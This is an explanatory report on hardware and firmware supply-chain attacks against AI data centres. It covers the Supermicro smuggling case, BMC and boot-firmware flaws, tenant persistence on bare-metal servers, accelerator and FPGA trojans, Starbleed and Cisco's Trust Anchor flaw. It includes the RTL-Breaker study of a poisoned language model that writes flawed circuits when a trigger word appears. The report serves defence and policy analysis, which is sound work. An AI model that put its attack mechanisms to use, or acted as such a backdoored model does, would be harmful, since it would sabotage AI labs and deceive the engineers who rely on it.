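A criminal case involving people linked to Supermicro is about smuggling, not spying. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants used a company in Southeast Asia as a false end customer. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, which is about five times the value of the data centre equipment that NBC counted as stolen in the United States since June 2026.

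The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer's compliance staff. They had staged thousands of these dummies in all. Some reappeared at a US Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

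One of the men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four charges in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

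Nobody has alleged that the real servers contained implants. The scheme deceived auditors and officials, and the Chinese customers presumably got what they paid for. The same trick would also work on a buyer. If warm air is enough to move a serial number from one machine to another, someone could put a genuine number on an altered server, and it would match the buyer's records.

Inspectors could have exposed the dummies by switching one on. Even if the smugglers had kept one working server in ten for show, testing three machines at random would have missed the dummies only about once in a thousand inspections. A working server with a false label is harder to catch. To identify it, an inspector needs an identifier built into the chip, such as the secret key that signs messages in the location checks described earlier.

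### How likely is an attack on an AI cluster?

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on 21 experts. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect China and Russia to be tempted to steal from AI data centres and to sabotage them, and they count hardware supply chain attacks among the neglected threats. A stolen model can represent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour. They also warn of tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment, and consider parts made in China especially risky.

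The small number of suppliers also helps attackers. A spy service that learns to alter one popular server can use the skill against most large laboratories. Having few suppliers also weakens the "blind buy", a defence Sager described in which a government buys equipment without the seller knowing who the customer is. A laboratory might buy a few switches that way, but it would struggle to hide an order for 50,000 accelerators from one of the few companies that make them.

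Haste probably adds to the risk. NIST's draft, discussed earlier, describes a hurried and poorly secured supply chain for AI hardware. A company that has waited months for servers may be reluctant to return a rack over a seal that looks wrong. This inference is reasonable, but none of the cases above tests it.

An attacker usually has easier options than intercepting hardware in transit, such as breaking in remotely or using an employee who has the right password. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich write that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years without being discovered. A spy service that can do this has less need to tamper with shipments.

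Sager added that cloud companies replace their hardware every few years, so an attacker who spends a year gaining a foothold may soon lose it. He also thought shared cloud machines made poor targets because each may serve many customers. That objection is much weaker for a training cluster, where thousands of machines may work on one model for one company.

An implant must also send out the data it collects. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich put the weights of a leading model at terabyte scale. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so an implant sending a million bits per second would need about 93 days to transmit it. A faster transfer would be easier to notice. Sager was pessimistic about catching stolen data by watching network traffic, because encryption and the traffic's volume hide so much, but a transfer this large gives the defender a chance of detecting it.

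The size of the weights matters much less if the implant only has to give attackers remote access. The NSA's beacon in Syria had to make contact, and people working remotely carried out the rest of the operation. An encryption key or an administrator's password is a few dozen bytes long and could be sent out in a fraction of a second. Sabotage may not require any outgoing traffic, although a device that works alone has to identify what to corrupt and when.

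None of the cases described here involved an implant in an AI training cluster. The closest are the trackers hidden in AI servers, which were reportedly meant to show where the servers went. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, since Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a breach in 2023.

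A laboratory with ordinary security is probably at greater risk from stolen passwords than from altered servers. That could change as laboratories improve their defences against remote attack. The NSA valued interdiction because it gave the agency a way into "hard target networks", and a laboratory that reached RAND's highest security levels would be such a target.

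## Altered firmware in servers, accelerators and network devices

A spy service can alter a server's firmware without soldering anything to the board. A technician with overnight access to the crated server can overwrite one of its memory chips without changing how the server looks. An intruder can sometimes make the same change over the network months later.

### From power-on to a running operating system

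Firmware is stored in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, as NIST explained when it announced its firmware guidelines. In a server, this memory is usually small flash chips on the circuit boards, separate from the disks. The baseboard management controller (BMC), the host's boot system, network cards, accelerators and storage controllers each have their own firmware.

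A typical server starts like this:

1. The BMC starts as soon as the server has power, and loads a small operating system from its own flash chip.
2. An administrator, often working through the BMC, switches on the host. The host processor runs the boot firmware from another flash chip. Modern servers use a type called UEFI, which replaced the older BIOS.
3. The boot firmware sets up the memory and finds the accelerators, network cards and other devices, which run firmware of their own.
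4. The boot firmware loads a short program, the bootloader, from a disk or over the network. If the administrator has turned on a feature called Secure Boot, it checks the bootloader's digital signature first.
5. The bootloader loads the operating system, which then starts the drivers and the training software.

Reinstalling the operating system or fitting a new disk replaces only what steps 4 and 5 load. The flash chips behind steps 1 to 3 keep their contents, so altered firmware there runs first at the next start and can change whatever loads after it. *Hardware-Enabled Security for Server Platforms* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of LoJax, malware from 2018 that exploited a weakness in UEFI to keep reinstalling itself. NIST has since withdrawn the draft and replaced it with another report, but this part of the explanation still holds.

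Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious boot code can sit either in the board's flash memory or on a disk partition. Replacing the disk would remove only the second kind.

An attacker who changes the firmware before delivery has a further advantage, because the buyer has never seen the machine unaltered. Many buyers install their own operating system when the machine arrives, but this does not remove the altered firmware.

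### What a compromised BMC can do

Nvidia security researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), whose code many server makers use, and wrote nine working attacks, according to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started, and entered the host's operating system without a password. They also wrote directly to the host's boot flash, which let them turn off Secure Boot.

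The test server had Secure Boot turned off and an unencrypted disk. A more carefully configured server would have resisted some of these steps, but writing to the boot flash did not depend on either weakness. AMI worked with Nvidia to patch the flaws.

Criminals have used malicious BMC firmware too. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) mentions iLOBleed, malware that hides in the firmware of an older HPE controller. Earlier research linked it to destructive attacks on servers.

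An attacker who only wants to delay a training run has a simpler job. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says that an intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could restart the server endlessly or send damaging voltage commands. Eclypsium sells firmware security and has an interest in alarming its readers, but any BMC can restart its server. Occasional restarts could delay an entire training run and look like ordinary hardware failures.

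### The management network and how an attack spreads

Administrators need a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) most when the server has crashed or won't start, so data centres connect BMCs to a separate management network that works without the host's operating system. If the operator sets it up properly, this network also keeps customers and ordinary staff from reaching the BMCs.

In May 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that answered from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 would send a password hash, a scrambled form of the password, to anyone who requested it. An attacker can test guesses against the hash offline, so the BMC records no failed logins. The weakness is part of IPMI 2.0, an older management protocol, and Dell says no patch exists, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose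 IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

Even unique factory passwords can be too short. Supermicro's passwords are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations, and Help Net Security reports an estimate that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. With six more random letters, the same search would take about 35,000 years. Lava recovered the factory passwords of two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines. The researchers went no further and told the company, which closed the exposure.

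Some of these mistakes happen because the host and the BMC share a network port. HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, says in Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* that after a configuration reset the BMC may join whatever network that port is connected to. His scan found roughly 51,000 devices answering IPMI requests on the internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports a higher runZero count of 86,000 exposed BMCs, perhaps because it includes BMCs that can be reached in other ways.

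Moore's figures for internal networks are more relevant to a large training cluster. An attacker who knew of the flaws he disclosed in August 2026 could get into about 33 percent of BMCs on those networks without cracking a password, up from roughly 12 percent before. The sample came from runZero's customers, so it may not represent AI laboratories. runZero also sells tools for finding such devices.

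An attack can also begin on the host. Many servers have an internal channel through which the host's operating system can send commands to the BMC, often without a separate password. An intruder with full control of one host can use this channel to reach its BMC, enter the management network, and attack other BMCs and their hosts. Eclypsium described this route for QCT servers in 2022, according to Vumetric's *Critical 'Pantsdown' BMC Vulnerability Affects QCT Servers Used in Data Centers* (2022).

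A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with eight in each server has 1,250 servers, each with a baseboard management controller (BMC). If all the BMCs share a password, an intruder who learns the password can control every one. Unique passwords prevent this, but identical BMCs have the same flaws, so an attack that bypasses the login on one will work on the rest. The operator can limit the damage by restricting which BMCs can send messages to each other. If they are divided into 25 isolated groups of 50, a compromised BMC can reach 49 others directly instead of 1,249.

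All the groups are still vulnerable through the servers that administrators use to manage them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the whole management system as a "Tier-0" network, the class that gets the strictest protection.

### The AMI login flaw

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), that let a remote attacker skip the login. The attacker could gain full administrative control by making a request look as if it came from the BMC's own host. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* lists Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the affected server makers.

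The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added this flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June, citing evidence of active attacks. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not identify the attackers or their targets, so no public evidence links the attacks to an AI cluster.

A fix exists. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* lists AMI firmware versions before 12.7 and 13.5 as vulnerable, and gives 16 July 2025 as the deadline for US federal agencies to act. A server owner who installed the fix late would also need to look for earlier intrusions, because the fix doesn't necessarily undo changes an intruder already made to the boot firmware.

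Moore disclosed 123 flaws across eight vendors in August 2026, and many had no fix at the time. One was a login flaw in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro uses in its newest servers and Nvidia uses in its BlueField network cards. A single flaw in shared firmware can therefore affect several companies' products, and each company has to deliver the fix to its own customers.

### Firmware signatures and how they fail

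A BMC can require a login before anyone sends it new firmware, then check the file's digital signature before accepting it. The maker holds a private key and builds the matching public key into the device. To release a firmware file, the maker computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with the private key. The device hashes the file it receives and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

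Signature checks can fail to protect firmware if the check has a flaw, someone steals the private signing key, or the device accepts an old version that the maker signed but that has known vulnerabilities.

To verify a firmware file's signature, Supermicro's BMCs hashed only the parts listed in a table inside the file. This flaw let an attacker change the table so that the BMC checked an untouched copy of the genuine firmware and then installed altered code. Nvidia's researchers found the flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) showed how his colleagues at the security company Binarly had bypassed the patch. They also found a similar flaw on another board, where the attack defeated the root of trust, the part of a device meant to check everything else.

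Supermicro issued new fixes, and Binarly got past those too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the January 2026 patches blocked the attack, after three rounds of patching in about a year. Ivanov cautions that on one board the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an intruder who already controls that system might be able to bypass it.

There is less evidence of real attacks using these flaws than in the AMI case. GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) records that CISA had noted no exploitation of one of the September 2025 flaws when it assessed the flaw that month. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports the same finding for one of the January 2026 flaws. An attacker also needed administrative access to the BMC, or had to trick an administrator into installing the file, so the flaws were more useful for keeping access than for gaining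 it.

Checking firmware updates does little against interdiction, because someone with physical access to the server can bypass the BMC's update process and write directly to the flash chip. The device therefore also needs to check its firmware every time it starts. On one Supermicro board, Ivanov found that the start-up check covered the bootloader but not the core of the BMC's operating system.

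An attacker with a stolen private key can sign malicious firmware that passes even a flawless check. The maker then has to stop every device from accepting the old key, which can be very difficult if the key is fixed in the chip. The attacks on AMI and Supermicro firmware did not involve a stolen key, but Ivanov reported that Supermicro used test keys to check parts of the boot process, which is worrying because companies may guard them less carefully. Supermicro replied that an additional check used its production keys.

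An attacker can install an old firmware version, which has a genuine signature, and exploit a hole that the maker has since fixed. In 2025, Ivanov could still downgrade one Supermicro board this way. The January 2026 patches stopped this on the boards he tested because the older files broke new layout rules. But Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, so the old signatures were still valid.

As a more general defence, the device can store the lowest firmware version number it will accept and raise it after each security fix. The owner then can't go back to an earlier version if the new one makes servers crash, which is a problem in the middle of a long training run.

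### Boot, accelerator and network card firmware

Altered boot firmware gives an attacker control of the host before the operating system starts its defences. Guo and Tomlinson consider such attacks feasible for someone who rents a whole server or has taken over its BMC. Interdiction also gives an attacker an opportunity to alter the firmware.

Accelerators run firmware that helps manage their memory, power and work. Altered firmware could in principle copy weights or slow the chip down while the host's operating system showed nothing unusual. Guo and Tomlinson say that accelerators and their firmware are often insufficiently monitored, but they give no example of malicious accelerator firmware in use. The public evidence for this threat is much weaker than for attacks on BMCs.

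Malicious firmware on a genuine network card could copy or change training data and gradients, just as a malicious card could. FPGA configuration files need protection similar to that for firmware.

### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's main guidance on these attacks is Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). It describes ways to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that still occur, and recover quickly. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* explains that the guidance covers all security-critical firmware, including that of BMCs, network controllers and graphics processors.

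Devices protect their firmware partly by checking the signatures on updates. To detect altered firmware, a device must measure its firmware before running it, by computing a hash and comparing it with the expected value. A server can also send signed measurements to a remote computer, which is called attestation. To recover, the device replaces the altered firmware with a trusted copy.

A separate root of trust would have made the Supermicro flaw less serious. Even after the BMC had accepted a malicious update, a chip with its own list of approved hashes could have detected the change at the next boot and restored the genuine version. Bartock and colleagues warn that an attacker who can exploit firmware can probably also defeat the security checks built into it, so the component that measures the firmware should be hard to alter.

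AMI describes three grades of server under SP 800-193. A "Protected" server resists changes but may be unable to repair itself. A "Recoverable" server can detect corruption and recover from it, and a "Resilient" server meets all the guidelines. A buyer who asks only whether a server follows SP 800-193 could get a much weaker machine than expected.

The model is good at keeping firmware genuine, but genuine firmware can have security flaws. AMI's login flaw was in code that AMI wrote and released, so a server could pass every signature check and still let an attacker in.

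### A bare-metal server between tenants

Cloud companies rent out some servers as "bare metal", which gives the customer the whole machine and full control of its operating system. This makes the internal channel to the BMC especially dangerous. *Lights Out* (2026), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, describes how a program with full privileges on the host can manage HPE's BMC without a password.

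A malicious tenant could use such access to alter the server's firmware before ending the rental. If the provider only wiped the disks and reinstalled the operating system, the altered firmware would remain when the next customer ran a training job. Eclypsium's 2019 Cloudborne research showed that malicious BMC firmware could survive a change of tenant.

Here is how a provider could apply NIST's model:

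| Part of the model | What the provider does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Closes the host's path to the BMC; allows only signed, current firmware | The signature check has a flaw, or someone has stolen the key |
| Detect | Measures the firmware of the BMC, host and cards after each rental | The provider relies on measurements from a compromised device, or leaves out a card |
| Recover | Rewrites the firmware from a trusted copy; resets settings and passwords | A compromised BMC only pretends to install the new copy, or the copy itself is out of date |

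The safest policy is to rewrite the firmware after every rental, even if the measurements look normal, using hardware that the tenant could not control. The provider also has to clear the accelerators' memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may otherwise be able to read what the last one left there.

Even when nearly all customers are honest, the risk from earlier tenants grows quickly with the size of a training job, because all its servers need to be clean. If one tenant in 1,000 alters a server's firmware and the server changes hands every month for three years, it will have had 35 earlier tenants by the final month. The chance that at least one of them altered the firmware is 1 − 0.999³⁵, or about 3.4 percent. For a laboratory that rents 100 such servers with independent histories, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 97 percent. The one-in-1,000 figure is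 invented, and real histories overlap because tenants often rent many servers at once.

A laboratory can avoid this problem by being a server's first and only tenant. It would still have to trust the factory, the shipper and the provider's administrators.

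## Altered circuits in accelerators and FPGAs

Rewriting a server's firmware does not remove a hardware trojan, because the malicious logic is part of the chip. The owner of an affected accelerator can only avoid triggering the trojan or replace the chip. If the trojan is in an FPGA's bitstream, the file that configures the chip's circuit, the owner can load a clean bitstream.

### Triggers and payloads

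A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which detects some rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm when that condition occurs. According to *CITADEL* (2026), a paper on generating realistic trojans for research, the payload might change the circuit's results, leak secrets or make the chip less reliable.

Suppose an attacker adds a small comparator and an extra gate to one multiplier in an accelerator. When the two inputs are a particular pair of numbers, the comparator (the trigger) switches on the gate (the payload), which flips the sign of the product. The multiplier gives the correct product for every other pair.

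A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones, so it finds this trojan only if the inputs include the pair that triggers it. Two 16-bit inputs have 2³² possible pairs, and a tester trying a billion random pairs per second would need about four seconds on average. If the trigger requires two particular pairs in succession, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities and the average wait is about 585 years. An even simpler trigger is a counter that switches on the payload after six months of operation, which a factory test lasting a few minutes will miss.

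Inspectors can also look for the extra space or power that a trojan uses. Attackers therefore keep the added logic small, so that its power use is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

### Where a trojan can enter a chip

Chip companies license some of an accelerator's design blocks ready-made from other firms, and a dishonest supplier could deliver one that contains a trojan. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, add that someone could alter the design files as they pass between companies, and that a single dishonest participant is often enough. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, also warn that a government could press a designer or a foundry (a chip factory) to alter products meant for export.

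Attackers can also tamper with a circuit through its design tools. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software translates the description into logic gates. A malicious tool can add a trojan after the engineers have reviewed their code. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates this with FINN, a set of tools that turns a neural network into an FPGA circuit. The attack inserted a trojan while the tools were generating code for the network's last layer. It left the original model and its weights unchanged and triggered no warnings in the design process. On a small development board, the finished circuit made more mistakes but ran at almost its normal speed.

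Engineers who use a language model to write Verilog also have to trust the model. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) describes a model deliberately poisoned with bad training examples. When a request for a 4-bit adder included the word "arithmetic", the model wrote a slower type of adder. In another test, a keyword made it write a component that gave a wrong output for one input pattern. These are toy circuits, and an experienced engineer might well notice such a change in a real design.

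*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that works while the model writes code and doesn't require retraining. It assumes that attackers will mostly hide triggers in text that doesn't affect the circuit, such as comments. Reviewers can also search the code afterwards. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to convert code into numerical form, then trains classifiers to find the module and line that contain a trojan. Its dataset has more than 17,000 designs.

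A search of the source code can't find a trojan added later, for example by the foundry, which receives the chip's full layout and could add gates to it. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) studies trojans inside standard cells, the small ready-made components from which designers build larger circuits. A diagram of how the cells connect would look normal, because the malicious logic is inside one of them.

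Packaging firms receive finished chips, so they would have difficulty changing a circuit. They could still substitute a different chip or add one next to the accelerator, and the sealed package would hide it. None of the demonstrations described here used either method.

### A trojan in a commercial accelerator design

Clements and Lao introduced the idea of hardware trojans in neural networks. The attacker chooses an input image and calculates the values it produces inside the network. The trojan's trigger detects those values, and its payload then changes the outputs of a few neurons just enough to produce the wrong answer, without changing the weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack required trojans in an average of 0.03 percent of the neurons in one layer, and predictions on ordinary test images did not change.

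This attacker has to know the network's structure and every weight before the foundry makes the chip. That is plausible for a device with one model wired into it, but most accelerators run models trained after the chip leaves the factory. Warnecke and colleagues avoided this problem with a trojan that the attacker can program later.

They put it in the deep learning processing unit (DPU), a commercial accelerator design from the FPGA maker Xilinx, and ran it on an FPGA board. The DPU's source code is public but encrypted, under a standard that earlier researchers had broken. The attack has four stages:

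1. Someone adds the trojan to the accelerator's design before or during manufacture. It has no effect yet.
2. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model it runs and works out which parameters to change.
3. The attacker loads the replacement parameters into the trojan.
4. The accelerator runs the model with the replacements and gives the wrong answer when a chosen pattern appears in the input.

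The DPU can't hold a whole model, so it repeatedly fetches parameters from the board's main memory. Warnecke and colleagues placed the trojan in the part that fetches them. The trojan compares the memory address of each request with a short stored list. When an address matches, a small switch sends the trojan's own values to the DPU's internal memory in place of some of the genuine ones, and the calculation starts with the altered parameters. The copy in main memory never changes, so a cryptographic check of the model does not detect the change.

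The test model recognised German traffic signs, and the attack was meant to make it classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. The trigger was a 50 × 50 pixel patch on a 200 × 200 pixel image, or 6.25 percent of its area. Warnecke and colleagues calculated the replacement parameters without the original training data, using 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city. They changed few parameters because each replacement takes up memory in the trojan.

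A larger patch required far fewer parameter changes. In software, with the method later used on the board, a patch covering 1 percent of the image needed 617 changes to succeed 90 percent of the time, while the 6.25 percent patch needed seven. The attack was less effective on the board because the DPU stores parameters as 8-bit numbers, and the conversion weakened it. With 30 changes it worked on 78.15 percent of triggered images, and beyond 40 changes the success rate levelled off at about 83 percent.

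| Measurement on the board | Result |
|---|---|
| Parameters replaced | 30 (0.069%) |
| Area of the image covered by the trigger | 6.25% |
| Success rate with the trigger | 78.15% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, 8-bit model without the attack | 94.49% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, with the attack | About 94% |
| Increase in circuit size | 0.24% |
| Extra processing time | None |

The 0.069 percent figure seems to count only the parameters in the model's last layer, where the changes are. Thirty parameters are 0.069 percent of about 43,500, which is close to the 44,032 weights in a last layer that connects 1,024 neurons to 43 types of sign. The whole network, a VGG-16, has more than 14 million parameters, so the attack changed far less than 0.069 percent of the model.

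Warnecke and colleagues call the attack reliable, but it fails on more than a fifth of triggered images. That failure rate might still be acceptable to a saboteur. They also simplified the experiment by loading the replacement parameters through a new bitstream. A trojan in a fixed chip would need a hidden way to receive them, which they did not build. They argue that the attack would carry over easily to chips with a similar architecture, such as Google's TPU, but they did not test this.

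### Later attacks and language models

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, shrank the trojan by hiding half of the attack in the model. They adjusted up to three neurons to produce unusually high values when the trigger appears in an image. On ordinary hardware, the model still gives the right answer. On the altered chip, the trojan checks a few bits from those neurons and, if they match, raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer. The single-neuron version succeeded on every triggered image in four standard tests, and the trojan added as little as 0.01 percent to the chip's area and power use.

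Those overheads are estimates from design software for an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process, not measurements from a finished chip. Amgain and colleagues also call the trojan undetectable, but they did not test that claim with any hardware detection methods, which they considered impractical. Their argument is reasonable, because a neural network has far too many internal states for testers to try them all. They limited the study to custom chips for small devices and left out GPUs.

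All of these attacks were on image classifiers. No one appears to have published a demonstration of an attack on a large language model through an altered circuit. The nearest work is *CacheTrap* (2025), which produces trojan-like behaviour in language models through memory faults while the model is running. This attack needs no change to the circuit, so it provides little evidence of what a malicious foundry could do. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* proposes combining a fixed chip with a small FPGA to protect language-model accelerators from supply chain attacks, among other threats, but a proposed defence isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

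Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such trojans have not been widely observed in deep learning accelerators. They cite known backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as a precedent, but *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes one 2012 discovery in an Actel FPGA more cautiously, as a bug that might be a backdoor.

### From inference to training

Warnecke and colleagues attacked inference, the use of a finished model. Their replacement parameters depended on the exact values of the other parameters, which the attacker had time to copy and study. During training, those values change at every step. A trojan that kept forcing 30 old values into a model would probably not create a backdoor, because the rest of the model might adjust to compensate.

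An attacker who plants hardware trojans in accelerators may not know the structure of the model they will train. A leading laboratory's next model doesn't exist when the foundry makes the chips, and its training software may store the parameters at different addresses in each run. The attacker would need up-to-date information from inside the laboratory and a way to reprogram the trojans in thousands of accelerators. Someone with that much access could probably alter the training code or data instead.

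Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, is an easier target. Warnecke and colleagues retrained their models on 4,400 images, and the attack's success rate stayed high after each of 20 passes through the data. The models and the changes to them were small, but many companies fine-tune models whose original weights are public, and an attacker could study those weights in advance.

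Crude sabotage needs much less knowledge. The *FINN-Tro* trojan used counters to switch on its payloads, either periodically or permanently, and the payloads altered the scores in the network's last layer. A similar trojan in a training accelerator could add errors after a set number of operations without identifying the model. The attacker would have little control over how those errors affected the model, and the operator might notice them.

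Mass production would help this attacker by putting the same trojan in many accelerators. In the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators, a false addition of 20 from one device shifted the average gradient by only 0.002. If all 10,000 had the trojan and it acted on the same weight at the same moment in each, the average would shift by the full 20. The errors would also enter the saved weights, so the damage would remain when the model moved to clean hardware, whereas an inference trojan like the one in the DPU affects the model only while it runs on the altered chip.

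A circuit trojan seems much more likely to make a training run slower or less accurate than to put a hidden backdoor in a large model. A trojan that leaked encryption keys would also avoid the problem of changing weights, though it would need a way to send the keys out.

### When the circuit is a file

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so each time they start, they reload it from a separate memory chip, usually flash. Ender and colleagues explain that an attacker can often read this configuration file, called the bitstream, directly from the memory or from the wires as the FPGA loads it. Some devices use a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, to load the bitstream. If the microcontroller is connected to a network, an attacker may be able to change the circuit remotely.

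An FPGA's owner can also reprogram it. As with firmware, a technician can check the bitstream's hash and reload an approved copy if the hash is wrong. This works only if the approved copy is clean. In the *FINN-Tro* attack, the design tools added the trojan, so the official file would contain it. An FPGA also has fixed circuits, including those that load the bitstream, and a foundry could alter these as it could an accelerator's.

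Manufacturers protect bitstreams with encryption and authentication. Encryption keeps the design secret, which makes it harder to copy or to alter in a useful way. Authentication is meant to make the FPGA reject any file that did not come from someone with the right key. In Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, the file ends with a tag, a short code computed from its contents and a secret key. The FPGA recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the two don't match.

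An FPGA needs both because encryption alone may not stop someone from changing a file. The 7-Series uses a common method called cipher block chaining, which splits the file into blocks of 128 bits. To recover block *i*, the FPGA calculates

*Pᵢ* = *D*(*Cᵢ*) ⊕ *Cᵢ₋₁*,

where *C* is an encrypted block, *P* is the original block, *D* is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ flips each bit of the first value wherever the second has a 1. If an attacker flips one bit of *Cᵢ₋₁*, the same bit of *Pᵢ* flips too. The previous block turns to nonsense, but an attacker who can guess what *Pᵢ* contains can change it into something else without knowing the key. Only the tag would expose the change.

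### Starbleed

Ender and colleagues found that 7-Series FPGAs followed commands in the bitstream before checking the authentication tag at its end. They used this flaw, which they named Starbleed, to make an FPGA decrypt its own encrypted bitstream. An altered command made the chip copy a small piece of the decrypted bitstream into a register, a tiny store inside the chip. The FPGA then rejected the altered bitstream and reset itself, but the reset did not clear that register. By repeating the process, the researchers recovered the complete bitstream of one chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes.

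The encrypted file also contained the key for the tag, so once the researchers had decrypted the file, they could produce an altered bitstream with a valid tag. An attacker could therefore add a trojan, and the FPGA would accept the altered bitstream as genuine. Earlier attacks on these chips had required lasers or sensitive measuring equipment, but Starbleed needed only access to the interface that loads the bitstream. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) says an attacker with detailed knowledge could sometimes carry out the attack remotely.

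The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx in September 2019, and the company confirmed the next day that it could not fix it without changing the silicon. The circuit that loads and checks the bitstream is fixed in the chip, so a new bitstream could not correct it. Owners could restrict access to the loading interface, but the slides for *Starbleed* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describe the available countermeasures as only making an attack harder. The 7-Series accounted for about 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue at the time. The older Virtex-6 chips were also partly vulnerable.

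Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips don't have the Starbleed flaw, so it would not have helped someone alter the UltraScale+ board that Warnecke and colleagues used. But Ender and colleagues mention that the security company F-Secure found weaknesses in one start-up mode of some UltraScale+ chips, which owners can avoid by using a mode that checks digital signatures. *Patching FPGAs* (2024) cites two other kinds of attack on UltraScale chips, one that analyses signals leaking from the encryption circuit and another that extracts keys by heating the chip with a laser.

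TU Graz (2023) uses such failures in its course slides to teach that a chip needs to authenticate a file before using it, and that designers should keep the part they can't patch as small as possible. FPGAs can stay in service for decades, so old 7-Series chips may remain in supporting equipment long after the main accelerators have been replaced several times.

### The flaw in Cisco's trust anchor

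Cisco used an FPGA in its Trust Anchor module, the root of trust meant to stop its routers, switches and firewalls from starting altered software. The module first went on sale in 2013 (Schneier, *Thangrycat*, 2019). In 2019 the security company Red Balloon Security disclosed that an attacker could bypass the start-up check by changing the FPGA's bitstream. The change would persist and could block future updates, according to the company's *Thrangrycat* (2019).

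In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues describe exploiting the relatively simple way a bitstream sets up the chip's input and output pins, which spared them from reconstructing the design inside. Bitstream formats are largely undocumented, but this result shows that an attacker may need to understand only a small part of one.

The attack required administrator access to the device. CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) describes a second flaw, in the web interface of Cisco's operating system, that could provide that access. A remote attacker who could already log in to the web interface could combine the two flaws to take full control of the device and then make the change permanent.

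Cisco could fix the web interface with an ordinary software update, but the trust anchor was harder to fix. Cisco offered no workaround and started developing software fixes for each affected product. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* reports that the discoverers thought a patch would reduce the risk but a complete fix would require new chips. An update can stop an administrator from rewriting the bitstream through Cisco's own software, but it probably can't make the FPGA reject a file written directly to its memory chip. A device an attacker had already altered might also block the update.

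Tenable's *Thrangrycat* notes that Cisco disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor module. Firmware Security's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability (CVE-2019-1649, cisco-sa-20190513-secureboot)* (2019) reproduces Cisco's advisory, which says the fault was in code that manages updates to an FPGA in the Secure Boot hardware. In both accounts, an attacker could alter the component that was supposed to verify everything else.

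### Accelerators and FPGAs compared

| | Accelerator with a fixed circuit | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the circuit | Designers, suppliers of blocks and tools, the foundry | The same people, plus anyone who can load a bitstream |
| When | Before the chip is finished | At any time, including after installation |
| Which devices | Usually a whole design or batch | A whole product line or one chosen device |
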